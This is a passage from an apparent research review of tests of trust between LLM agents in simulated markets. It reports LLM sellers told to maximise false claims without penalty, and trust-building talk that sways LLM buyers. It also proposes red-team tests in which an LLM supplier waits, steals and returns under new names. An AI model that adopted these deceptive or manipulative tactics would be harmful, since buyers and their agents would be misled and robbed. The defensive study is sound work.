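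Yang and colleagues tested sellers that tried to exploit the rule. They instructed each model to make as many false claims as it could without triggering the penalty. The models made too many to avoid it, and 47% to 77% of their added claims were false. The sellers lost reputation but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

A seller that calculated the limit perfectly would mislead only 2.3%. Yang and colleagues call this the worst case, but it is the worst only among sellers that never trigger the penalty. The clumsy sellers did at least ten times as much harm, and a cheat may accept the penalty if the sales are large enough. The simulations also lasted only five or six rounds, which left little time for a seller to build a reputation and then exploit it.

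### What agents say about trust and what they do

If a tester asks a buying agent how much it trusts a supplier, the answer can be misleading, as Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) found in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*. They tried to build trust between two copies of the same model with friendly conversation, a scripted exchange, or instructions describing an existing relationship. They then gave the model a psychological questionnaire about trust, offered it 36 imaginary investments, or tried to change its mind on disputed questions.

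The methods that most increased trust on the questionnaire often differed from those that most increased investment or persuasion. Across methods, the three measures were either barely correlated or strongly negatively correlated. A test of a staged scheme should therefore record what the buying agent does with its money.

The investments had budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. When no one tried to build trust, one model's average investment fell from 58% of the smallest budget to 33% of the largest, while another's averaged 75% of both. Some models may become more careful as the stakes rise, but a buyer can't rely on this. Each budget was also a separate question, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would raise their limits sensibly as a supplier built up a record.

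The persuasion results are more worrying for a buyer. All the ways of building trust made the models more likely to change their answers, even though the arguments were identical and the trust-building conversation was unrelated to the question. A supplier could try to build trust with a buying agent in the same way before delivering anything. A realistic test should let the attacker talk to the agent and check that the conversation can't change the limits.

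### What remains untested

The table compares the tests. "Programmed" means that ordinary software followed a fixed strategy or formula.

| Test | Did the attacker adapt? | Did stakes rise with trust? | Could a cheat take a new name? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr and Cohen | No, but it used several planned strategies | Only in Basic Trunits | Yes | Programmed |
| Salehi-Abari and White | Yes, it calculated when to cheat | No | No | Programmed |
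| He and colleagues (A-Trust) | No | No | No | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o |
| Li and colleagues (DynaTrust) | No | No | No, but the system replaced isolated agents with clean copies | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Yang and colleagues | In one test, under an instruction to game the rule | Partly, because trusted sellers reached more buyers | No | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
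| Buyl and colleagues | No attacker | No, though budgets differed | No | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |

None of these tests combines a language-model attacker that learns the rule and can return under a new name with a buyer that raises its limits as trust grows. Other experiments have similar gaps. The experiments on gradual trust had rising stakes but used people. The simulated attacks on Anduin and AgentValve included false identities, but no language model decided when to cheat. Anthropic's scout lied at a fixed rate.

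The missing combination matters because each part makes the others more dangerous. A cheat has a reason to wait if limits rise over time, can work out how long to wait if it knows the rule, and can use what it learned last time if it can return under a new name. Every language model in the table also dates from 2025 or earlier. A newer model might plan a theft better, or might be more reluctant to steal.

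Testing the combination wouldn't require real money. A researcher could give a model the dataset scheme's rules, an instruction to maximise profit and a price for each new name, then let it play the supplier hundreds of times and keep notes on what worked. The test would also need honest suppliers that occasionally make mistakes, to show how many of them the buyer wrongly drops.

The researcher should also have ordinary software search for the most profitable sequence of deliveries and thefts. Yang and colleagues' sellers were poor at calculating how much cheating they could get away with, and a scheme tested only against such sellers may look safer than it is. The language model is still necessary because it can do things the search would miss, such as persuading the buying agent to make an exception.

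By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without a theft would rule out only theft rates above about 1%, and only if the model behaved in the tests as it would in a real market.
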